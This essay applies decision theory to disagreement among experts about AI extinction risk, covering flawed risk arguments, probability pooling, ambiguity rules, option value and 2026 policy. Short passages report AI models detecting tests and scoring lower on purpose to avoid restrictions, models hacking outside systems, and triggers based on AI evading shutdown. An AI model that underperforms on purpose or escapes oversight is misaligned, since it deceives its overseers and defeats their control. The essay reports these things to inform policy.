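Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks excellent, so you give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and you put the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed at only 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which is nearly all of the total and about 1,000 times the report's figure.

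A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. One study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The strange-matter analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of at least one error. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high and the physics is well understood. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

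Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid every action that nobody can prove safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but with no plausible mechanism, not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10 percent raises the overall estimate to about one in 10 million, 100 times the report's figure.

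The next dispute was about whether the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory, could produce a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist who had co-written the main safety study, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number. The written study made a better case, with three arguments that would all have to fail before there was any danger. Black holes of this kind should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that the Earth would have stopped. If they didn't keep a charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

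Ord and colleagues praised this approach but wanted more checks. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They saw no good argument for a figure that low. CERN went ahead in 2008, and no disaster has followed. That doesn't settle who was right, since there would almost certainly have been no disaster even if the risk had been one in a million.

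### Applying the formula to a skeptic's estimate

The skeptics' 0.12 percent is far larger than any collider estimate, but the formula can still change it a lot. The result depends on how likely the skeptics' argument is to be wrong and how dangerous AI would be if it is.

| Chance that the skeptic's argument is wrong | If the risk is then 1% | If the risk is then 10% | If the risk is then 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
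| 1% | 0.13% | 0.22% | 0.32% |
| 10% | 0.21% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 0.56% | 5.1% | 10.1% |

The last figure matches the linear pool, which also gives each side an even chance of being right. Doubt has much less effect on the worried expert's estimate. If there is a 10 percent chance that her argument is wrong, and the risk would then be 1 percent, her estimate falls only from 20 to 18.1 percent. Jensen Huang's "0% chance" also fails as a final estimate. Even if his argument implies zero risk, someone who thinks it has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and that the risk would then be 10 percent, should put the overall risk at 0.5 percent.

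However, a physicist's estimate of one in a billion comes from a particular calculation, while a forecaster's 0.12 percent is usually an overall judgment. The forecaster may already have allowed for being wrong, in which case applying the formula would count the same doubt twice. The minister should ask each skeptic what her estimate would be if her main argument were certainly correct, and how likely she thinks the argument is to be wrong. If she answers 0.12 percent to the first question, that figure still has to be adjusted for the chance that her argument is wrong.

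Skeptics can also reply as CERN did, with several arguments in sequence. They might argue that progress will be slow, that capable systems would have no reason to attack people, and that safeguards would stop an attack. If each argument has a 20 percent chance of failing, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is only 0.8 percent. But the failures may be related. If AI improves much faster than skeptics expect, developers will also have less time to discover dangerous behavior and build safeguards against it.

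AI also differs from the colliders in that its risk estimates are not tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point against the view that worrying about AI means giving in to any story that is terrible enough, however improbable. Even the skeptics' 0.12 percent is about 1 in 830. The minister therefore does not need an argument about one-in-a-billion risks to take AI seriously, though she may still reasonably disagree with the worried experts about how much precaution it justifies.

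The collider case is closer to AI than the earthquake and ice sheet cases are, in that some of the people who judged the machine safe worked for the laboratory building it. Ord and colleagues recommend dividing such an assessment between a "blue team" that tries to estimate the risk objectively and a "red team" that tries to show that the danger is real, with each criticizing the other's work in turn. AI companies and governments could do the same with a safety case for a new model. But a collider's design is fixed, and its operators can leave it off while others check the analysis. An AI model may have a more capable successor within months, before anyone has found a mistake in the first safety case.

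## How should a decision be made when no single probability is warranted?

A skeptic's 0.12 percent needs correcting if the argument behind it could be wrong. Some critics would ignore that figure altogether, along with the worried experts' 20 percent. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a sound basis for any such number. They accept forecasting as research but object to governments using the forecasts to justify policy.

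### The case against extinction probabilities

Most risk estimates come from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing a different reference class might change the insurer's estimate by 20 percent. The reference classes people have suggested for AI extinction include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

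A good theory can support a probability estimate even when there are no past cases to count. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists can use thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones should happen, much as seismologists do with earthquakes. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI.

A forecaster with neither past cases nor a theory to support her estimate can still ask people to trust her track record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why that fails for rare events. One forecaster always gives the true probability. Another does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so she overstates every risk smaller than that. To be 95 percent sure that the first would get the better score, you would need about 100 million forecasts from each under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier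 score.

Combining the forecasts would not help if they all lack a basis. Shendruk (2026) says in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that combining them only turns many baseless numbers into one. The numbers may not even show how worried someone is. For example, Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent.

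Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts the release of AI models burdens the people who would have used them, and that it owes those people a justification. In a liberal democracy, they say, the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

### Can a government do without a number?

One reply is that a government's decisions imply numbers even when it refuses to state them. *Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think (about trade-offs)* (Chappell, 2024) argues that people who refuse to quantify are often counting something as zero without admitting it. Suppose a policy is worth adopting only if the chance of catastrophe is above 5 percent. A minister who rejects it is acting as though the chance is no higher than that, even if she never states a figure.

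Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Taken strictly, the second condition gives catastrophe no weight, since a policy that meets it must be justified by its other benefits. Some good policies will pass, but a precaution that does little harm will still fail if its only benefit is a lower risk of extinction.

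Governments also act on dangers that nobody can quantify well. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, so there is hardly any record for estimating the chance of another nuclear war, but governments still spend heavily on preventing one. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that everyone accepts that nuclear weapons can destroy cities, while reasonable people doubt that AI could escape human control. That is a real difference, but the political argument also applies to a government that decides against precautions, because it exposes people to a risk that many of them reasonably think is serious.

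In a more sympathetic reply, published on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2026, the author compares science to a court, which excludes rumors even when they would be useful evidence. Strict standards make science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated how much warming carbon dioxide would cause in 1896, about 80 years before anything like a scientific consensus. The author still wants to keep the standards, arguing that looser ones would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than careful AI laws.

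But with AI, decision makers may not have 80 years. In a randomized trial by METR, AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make programmers slightly slower. When METR's researchers moved on to tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down because programmers were dropping out or changing their tasks to avoid working without AI. The author hopes that scientists can still agree on enough to support technical standards in time. In this reply, the author concedes much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about the evidence, and mainly disputes whether governments can wait for better evidence.

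Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, questions whether even an accurate probability would help. He describes a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never seriously asked whether laptops and game consoles would meet it instead of mainframes. A minister could likewise have the right probability of catastrophe and still prepare for the wrong kind. So she needs descriptions of what might happen as well as numbers, but she must still decide how much to spend on each possibility.

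### Choosing without one probability

A single decision shows only that a person is acting as if the probability is above or below some level, and several decisions together may not fit any one probability, so the claim that every decision implies a probability is slightly too strong. Daniel Ellsberg gave the classic example in 1961. Urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B also holds 100 red and black balls, but in unknown proportions. You win $100 if you correctly guess the color of a ball drawn at random from one of the urns. Many people would rather bet on urn A, whichever color they must bet on. If they thought black had less than a 50 percent chance in urn B, they should prefer urn B when betting on red, so no single probability explains both choices.

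Urn B involves **ambiguity**, which is uncertainty about which probability is the right one to use. A minister with experts at 20 and 0.12 percent is in a similar position. Economists have proposed several rules for such cases, and it helps to write them in the same terms. Let p be the probability of catastrophe without a new policy and L the loss if it happens. If a policy a costs c and reduces the probability by a share r, its expected result is

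EV(a, p) = −c − L × p × (1 − r)

Doing nothing has c = 0 and r = 0.

The simplest rule is to pool the experts' probabilities and choose the option with the highest expected value under the pooled probability. Yang's *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) traces linear pooling to Stone (1961) and DeGroot (1974).

**Maxmin expected utility** means choosing the option whose worst expected result is best (utility is the value that the decision maker gives to a result):

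choose a to maximize [lowest EV(a, p) for any p in P]

where P is the set of probabilities she considers possible. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, showed which assumptions about a person's preferences lead to this rule. It explains Ellsberg's urns, because in the worst case urn B contains no balls of the color you guess. It also explains why people like to hedge. If you toss a coin to choose your color, you have an even chance of winning whatever is in urn B.

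**Minimax regret** comes from Leonard Savage's work on statistics, including *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (Savage, 1951). Regret is how much worse an option turns out, in expectation, than the best option for someone who knew the right probability:

regret(a, p) = [highest EV(b, p) for any option b] − EV(a, p)

The decision maker finds the largest possible regret for each option and chooses the option where it is smallest. Savage later lost faith in such methods. The 1972 edition of his book *Foundations of Statistics* lists minimax rules among "ill-founded" devices and gives personal probabilities the central role.

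### Three policies

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and the minister can adopt a policy that cuts its probability by a tenth. If the probability is 20 percent, the policy lowers it to 18 percent and saves 20 units on average. If the probability is 0.12 percent, the policy saves only 0.12 units. A policy that costs 1, 5 or 15 units therefore breaks even at a probability of 1, 5 or 15 percent, respectively.

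The policy that costs 5 units is worth adopting under the linear pool of the two experts' estimates, which is 10.1 percent, because it reduces the expected loss by about 10 units. It is not worth adopting under the logarithmic pool, which is 1.7 percent, because the reduction is only 1.7 units. Maxmin favors adopting it, because in the worst case, where the worried expert is right, the expected loss is 185 units with the policy and 200 without it. Minimax regret also favors adopting it. If the minister adopts the policy and the skeptic is right, she wastes 4.88 units, whereas if she rejects it and the worried expert is right, she misses a net saving of 15.

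| Cost of policy | Expected value, linear pool | Expected value, logarithmic pool | Minimax regret | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| 5 | Adopt | Reject | Adopt | Adopt |
| 15 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Adopt |

The minister can adopt the cheapest policy, or any policy with these effects that costs less than 1.7 units, without deciding why the experts disagree, because all four methods favor it. She can reject any that costs more than 20 units, since even the worried expert would consider it a waste. For policies between those limits, her choice depends on the method, so she should spend time working out whom to trust.

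The rules give the same answer much more often than the experts do. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* pairs maxmin with a stricter standard, under which one option is clearly better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. By that standard, the minister has no clear answer even for the cheapest policy, because the skeptic expects it to save only 0.12 units at a cost of 1. Waiting for both experts to recommend a policy would rule out any policy that costs more than 0.12 units.

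Minimax regret and the equal-weight linear pool give the same answers for all three policies. They always agree when there are two experts and the minister can only adopt or reject a single policy, because both methods then favor adopting it if it costs less than the average of the two experts' expected savings. A minister who minimizes regret to avoid weighing the experts therefore acts as if she trusted them equally.

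This match disappears when she has more options. Suppose she could also speed up AI development, which would bring benefits worth 12 units but raise the probability of catastrophe by a fifth. This would lose 28 units overall if the worried expert is right and gain nearly 12 if the skeptic is right. Someone minimizing regret would never choose this option, but it changes how the other two compare. If the skeptic is right, adopting the 5-unit policy now means missing a gain of nearly 12 as well as wasting nearly 5, for a regret of 16.6. The largest regret from doing nothing is still 15, so she would now give up the precaution, which is odd because the only change is an added option she would never choose.

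Maxmin has a different weakness. In this example the worst case is always the highest estimate, so the skeptic's opinion has no influence. If a third adviser said 90 percent and the minister included that figure, maxmin would justify paying up to 90 units for the same policy. She therefore has to decide which opinions are credible enough to include before she applies maxmin, which has no rule for making that choice.

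### How much should ambiguity count?

There are rules between the linear pool and maxmin. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep a weight w for each probability, but also let the decision maker give extra importance to bad expected results:

value of a = w₁ × φ(EV(a, p₁)) + w₂ × φ(EV(a, p₂)) + …

The function φ describes how much she dislikes ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the rule is the same as a linear pool. The more sharply φ bends, the more weight the rule gives to the worst expected result, and in the limit it becomes maxmin.

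By the two experts' figures, the expected losses are 195 and 16.08 units with the 15-unit policy, and 200 and 1.2 without it. A plain average favors rejecting the policy. If the minister squares the losses before averaging, she gets about 19,100 with the policy and 20,000 without it, so she should adopt it. If she raises them to the power of 1.2 instead, she gets 294 with the policy and 289 without it, so she should reject it. This rule has the advantage of separating what she believes about the experts from how cautious she wants to be, but she, not the experts, has to choose φ.

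Yang describes another intermediate rule, which uses a range of weights on the experts. Suppose the minister is sure only that the worried expert deserves between 25 and 75 percent of the weight. Maxmin then uses the highest pooled probability in that range, which is 15.03 percent, so the 15-unit policy narrowly passes. If the range is 30 to 70 percent, the highest pooled probability is 14 percent and the policy fails.

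Yang also considers whether a person's attitude to ambiguity might depend on which experts disagree. In one example, a decision maker gives 80 percent of the weight to two trusted experts and 20 percent to two others. She leans toward the pessimist when the trusted pair disagree, but toward the optimist when only the less trusted pair do.

Suppose the trusted pair put the risk at 20 and 0.12 percent, and the other two experts both put it at 5 percent. With the weights in Yang's example, the decision maker acts as if the risk is 13 percent. If the pairs swap estimates, she acts as if it is 5 percent. Fixed weights, split equally within each pair, would give 9 percent in the first case and 6 percent in the second. She would therefore pay 10 units for the policy only in the first case, and someone using fixed weights would reject it in both.

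Yang explains this pattern partly by feelings. Disagreement among the people you rely on most is worrying, while believing an optimist is pleasant, and one you give little weight can't mislead you much. This describes how someone might behave, but a minister needs a better reason. She could argue that when the best-informed people disagree, the evidence must be poor, whereas disagreement between poorly informed people may show only that they are poorly informed. That would justify extra caution when the best-informed people disagree, but it wouldn't justify favoring the optimist when poorly informed people do.

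In another of Yang's examples, the decision maker judges each option by the median of three experts' valuations, because she suspects that the highest is too optimistic and the lowest too pessimistic. Whether she should hedge then depends on whether the lone dissenters are optimists or pessimists. Suppose the experts value one safety program at 0, 0 and 2, and another at 0, 2 and 0. Each has a median of 0, but the experts value an even split between them at 0, 1 and 1, which has a median of 1, so she gains by dividing her money. If they instead value one program at 2, 2 and 0 and the other at 2, 0 and 2, each has a median of 2 but an even split has a median of only 1, so dividing her money makes her worse off.

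These rules all start from experts' probabilities. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, thinks a single probability hides how much an expert doesn't know. For example, a die might have a star on one side, two blank sides and three hidden sides. One side in six definitely has a star, which Lohn calls the Belief in a star. Up to four sides in six could have one, which is its Plausibility. The gap between the two is ignorance.

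An expert who gives catastrophe a 25 percent probability might have strong evidence on both sides, with a Belief of 25 percent and a Plausibility of 25 percent. She might instead know almost nothing, with a Belief of 0.1 percent and a Plausibility of 99.7 percent. Lohn points out that the concerned and skeptical groups in the 2023 study could even have had the same Belief in catastrophe and disagreed only about the evidence against it and how much remains unknown. He recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

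The answers would be useful but hard to turn into a decision. If the minister treated Plausibility as the highest possible probability and applied maxmin, the well-informed expert's answers would justify paying up to 25 units for one of her policies, while those of the expert who knows almost nothing would justify paying nearly 100. Lohn himself warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always limits on probability, and that different ways of combining experts give very different results. If two experts assign 15 and 20 percent to catastrophe and leave the rest unassigned, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32 percent. If they instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, it is 3 or 4 percent, depending on the formula.

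### When a precaution could add to the danger

The three-policy example assumes that each policy cuts the risk by a tenth, which the experts might also dispute. A reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay shows how a total risk estimate can mislead. If people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the overall risk from asteroids would be close to zero, but it would be a mistake to cancel the deflection program for that reason. Some skeptics about AI likewise expect governments to act in time, so the minister should ask them how high the risk would be if she did nothing.

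A policy might also make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. Another reader objected that if nobody can forecast the risk reliably, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. The objection is fair, but restrictions could still increase the risk.

Suppose the minister thinks a policy might raise the probability of catastrophe by a tenth instead of lowering it. Under maxmin, the worst case for the 1-unit policy is now that the worried expert is right and the policy backfires, for an expected loss of 221 units. Doing nothing has a worst case of 200, so she should reject even the 1-unit policy. Minimax regret also favors doing nothing, because the largest regret is 21 units if she adopts the policy and 19 if she doesn't.

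Under the two rules that seemed most favorable to precaution, she would now reject it, however unlikely the backfire is. To avoid this, she needs at least a rough idea of how likely it is. With the linear pool, the 1-unit policy is worth adopting if its chance of backfiring is below about 45 percent, and the 5-unit policy if that chance is below about 25 percent.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar objection to the **precautionary principle**, which holds that governments should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a mild version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions prohibit an activity until someone shows that it is safe. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argued that the strong principle forbids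 every course of action, including both inaction and regulation, because regulation also creates risks. A ban on a new drug protects patients from its side effects but leaves some of them untreated. Slowing AI could delay medical advances or let a less careful country take the lead.

Defenders of precaution can reply that the mild version survives this objection because it only rules out one excuse for delay. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes a similarly mild argument about AI. It argues that even a 1 percent chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent research and precautions, but it leaves open what those precautions should be. Both of the minister's pooled estimates exceed 1 percent, though they cover a longer period.

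Sunstein himself accepted a narrower principle, under which governments should pay special attention to the worst case when nobody can estimate a catastrophe's probability, while considering what the precautions cost and what risks they create. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limited maxmin to cases where decision makers lack reliable probabilities, some options have unacceptable outcomes, and people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The threat must also be realistic, which rules out invented disasters.

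AI meets some of these conditions better than others. Extinction is unacceptable, and the experts' probabilities are unreliable. But many people care a great deal about what AI could bring, including cures for diseases that will otherwise kill them. Gardiner's argument therefore supports precautions that would give up little of this benefit more strongly than it supports a long halt to AI development.

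### Losses too large to price

The minister's results also depend on the loss of 1,000 units she assigned to a catastrophe. If the loss is 3,000 units, the logarithmic pool supports the 5-unit policy too. At 1,500 units, the linear pool supports the 15-unit policy. At 125,000 units, even the skeptic's 0.12 percent justifies the 15-unit policy. The value assigned to the loss can therefore matter as much as the choice of pooling rule, and AI experts have no special knowledge of what that value should be.

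Some people think extinction would be vastly worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it would also prevent all future lives. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the resulting argument to Pascal's wager, which says it is rational to believe in God even if his existence is very unlikely, since unbelief risks an eternity in hell. If the loss is infinite, every option that leaves any chance of extinction has an infinitely bad expected value, so comparing expected values can't show that a policy that halves the risk is better than one that leaves it unchanged.

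A finite but enormous loss creates a similar problem. Suppose someone describes a disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance and a loss of a quadrillion units. Its expected loss is a million units, 5,000 times the 200 units that the worried expert expects from an AI catastrophe with a loss of 1,000 units. A minister who followed expected value would have to turn her attention to the new story, and then to any even less likely one with a large enough loss.

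One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but small risks can add up. A minister who ignored anything below 1 in 10,000 would ignore a thousand separate dangers with a chance of 1 in 100,000 each, even though their total risk is about 1 percent. She also has to decide whether the threshold applies to the risk or to the amount by which her policy reduces it. The skeptic's 0.12 percent is about 1 in 830, but a policy that cut it by a tenth would prevent a catastrophe in only about 1 in 8,300 cases. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, she would count the risk but ignore the benefit of reducing it.

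Another response is to set a maximum value for any loss. This prevents unlikely scenarios from dominating the budget, but it treats all disasters above the maximum as equally bad. Someone who sets the maximum at the death of everyone alive gives no extra weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent.

The case for acting on AI does not have to rely on future generations or minute probabilities. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) counts only people alive today. Gowers, a mathematician who is unsure how worried to be, notes that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent (meaning 0.1 percentage points) would save more than eight million lives on average. That would be worth a great deal of effort, but whether anyone could achieve it depends on which expert is right. It would require removing one part in 200 of a 20 percent risk,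 but five-sixths of a 0.12 percent risk.

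## What can governments do while the disagreement lasts?

A government that acts before the experts agree may adopt a rule that proves useless or harmful and is hard to repeal, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the **evidence dilemma**. AI systems improve from month to month, while major laws usually take years and evidence about risks comes slowly.

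The report's own findings aged quickly. In February 2026, it said that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, a new model could do three-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. The report also said that AI agents could not yet operate on their own for long enough to escape human control. The Hugging Face hack in July fell far short of a lasting loss of control, but it would have surprised a government that relied only on the February assessment.

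More than 100 experts from both sides of the dispute contributed to the report. Hinton was a senior adviser, and so were Narayanan and Dietterich, who had declined to take the AI Impacts survey because of its premises. Kapoor was one of the writers. Bengio and colleagues give no probability for loss of control. They write that some experts consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be so severe. They attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it. The report recommends no policies and, according to its disclaimer, does not necessarily represent any contributor's views.

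People who reject extinction probabilities could therefore work on the same document as someone who gives 10 percent, and nobody had to accept an average. The drawback is that "some experts" could mean one in twenty or half of them, and a minister can't tell whether experts' estimates differ by a factor of two or of 167. The report is more useful on what nobody knows yet, such as how capable a model must be before the risk of losing control would justify mandatory precautions.

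### Measures that make sense on both views

The minister can sort measures by asking what each would achieve under either expert's view.

| Measure | If the skeptic is right | If the worried expert is right |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting, outside testing, security, emergency plans | Fewer cyberattacks, thefts and accidents | The same, plus earlier warning of something worse |
| Tools and legal powers for slowing development later | Mostly wasted money, and a power that officials could misuse | A later slowdown becomes possible |
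| A halt now | Long delays to medicine and other benefits, for little safety | Possibly a large fall in risk, if other countries join |

Better reporting and security are worth having even if AI could never cause extinction. If the minister sees a 15 percent chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack causing $100 billion in damage by 2031, measures that cut this chance by a twentieth would prevent $750 million in damage on average. LeCun and Christiano, who are on opposite sides of the disagreement, both think the labs' security is poor.

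Reporting and testing can also narrow the dispute. Developers know what went wrong during training and how their models did on internal tests, but they keep much of this secret, so outside experts on both sides have to guess.

The order in which governments adopt these measures also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized OpenAI's proposed framework because it lists obligations, such as evaluations of severe risks and comparable transparency reports, without stating what must be in place first. If a government requires such evaluations before it employs anyone who can check them, it will not know how far to trust the results.

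### Paying for the option to slow down later

Some measures are worthwhile only because they keep a choice open until more is known. Economists call this benefit **option value**.

Suppose again that a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and that the minister thinks the two experts are equally likely to be right. Slowing AI development would do 30 units of harm and cut the risk of catastrophe by a quarter. If the worried expert is right, the slowdown prevents 50 units of expected harm, for a net gain of 20. If the skeptic is right, it prevents 0.3 units, for a net loss of 29.7. Slowing down today would therefore lead to an average net loss of nearly 5 units.

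Now suppose that in two years the minister will learn which expert is right. She would like to slow development only if it is the worried one, but she'll need inspectors, legal powers and ways to verify what companies are doing, and these take two years to build. If she pays for them now, she has an even chance of gaining 20 units later and otherwise does nothing. The option is worth

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 units

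The ability to slow development is worth up to 10 units to her, even though using it today would be a mistake. If she gave the worried expert only an 8 percent chance of being right, for a pooled risk of 1.7 percent, the ability would still be worth 1.6 units.

Real evidence will be less clear. Suppose she can expect only a warning sign, with a 60 percent chance of appearing if the worried expert is right and a 5 percent chance if the skeptic is. Slowing down only after a warning gains 0.5 × 0.6 × 20 − 0.5 × 0.05 × 29.7, or about 5.3 units. If the warning comes so late that a slowdown would cut the risk by only an eighth, the slowdown would save at most 25 units and cost 30, so the option is worth nothing. The example also leaves out the risk of catastrophe during the two years of waiting, and Christiano puts the risk for the next year alone at 4 percent.

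The value of a slowdown also depends on what people do with the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

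### What the AI companies' employees asked for

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government for something close to this option. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatories, warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that society may need "the option to buy time". Because no company or country wants to slow down alone while its competitors continue, the signatories want the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI research.

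The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people with very different estimates of the risk could sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race", while John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted to establish that coordination might become necessary. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the statement launched with 1,134 names, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The number shows wide support for having the option to slow down, but not how likely the signatories think a catastrophe is.

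The official response so far consists mostly of testing and reporting. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary one-page accord at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The accord refers only vaguely to future laws. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

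The United States has also arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But none of these steps would let a government slow all the leading developers at once. China may not want to help build tools that would, since it called the American proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

### Agreeing on what would count as evidence

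A government with the power to slow development must still decide when to use it. It can decide in advance by making a **trigger-based commitment**, which states that if a particular thing happens, a particular response will follow. Twelve companies published or updated voluntary safety frameworks in 2025, and these frameworks include some commitments of this kind. Legislators could put such commitments into law.

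Such a commitment can suit both sides because they disagree about whether its condition will be met. Suppose a law would impose the slowdown from the earlier example if evaluators found that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown. The worried group in the 2023 study put the chance of such a finding by 2030 at 25 percent, and the skeptics put it at 1 percent.

The worried group put the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent in that case, so the slowdown would save 62.5 units and cost 30. They would value the law today at 0.25 × 32.5, or about 8 units. The skeptics put the risk at only 1 percent even then, so they would expect the slowdown to lose 27.5 units. But they think the slowdown has only a 1 percent chance of happening, so their expected loss from the law today is about 0.3 units. They could accept the law in return for a small concession, such as a promise of no earlier restrictions,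 without either side changing its estimate.

The same figures show why the deal is fragile. If evaluators reported these abilities, the skeptics would still consider the slowdown a mistake, so they would have a reason to argue that the trigger had not really been met.

Vague wording makes that easy. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but outsiders cannot observe what a company believes. Even careful wording can leave room for argument, as it did over whether the Hugging Face hack counted as "power-seeking" under the 2023 study's question.

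Triggers can also come too late. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. In some experiments, models scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Rules that apply only above a certain amount of training computation have a similar weakness, because developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers.

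Governments can act when tests fail to rule out a danger, without waiting for proof that it exists. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This approach protects people earlier but causes more false alarms.

Companies that judge whether their own triggers have been met have a reason to interpret them generously. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company, with roughly an employee's access, and wants the government to be able to block dangerous models through a defined procedure. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports both proposals but thinks disputed judgment calls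 are unavoidable because the science of assessing these risks is still so poor. He would rather leave those calls to the government than to the companies.

Amodei's proposed waiting period would require fewer such judgments. For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. The rule would not require proof that the model was dangerous, but someone would have to decide whether it was "much more capable".

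### Restrictions and laws so far

The US government showed in June 2026 that it can restrict AI very quickly. On 10 June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei wanted mandatory testing, and perhaps stricter rules later if the threat grew. Two days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order covered the company's own foreign employees.

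Anthropic shut off both models because it could not reliably screen users by nationality (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). The order's stated concern was use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*). The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*).

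The order dealt with misuse, so it says little about how the government would respond to a warning about loss of control. But it shows what can happen without preparation. Because there was no way to screen users, a measure against foreign access also cut off Americans. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), so other developers could not tell what would trigger a similar one. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented and reported doubts about its legality.

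The European Union (EU) has instead given permanent powers to a public authority, the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a commentary on the report of the same name, BISI considered it uncertain whether these powers would be enough to deal with AI whose abilities outpace its safeguards.

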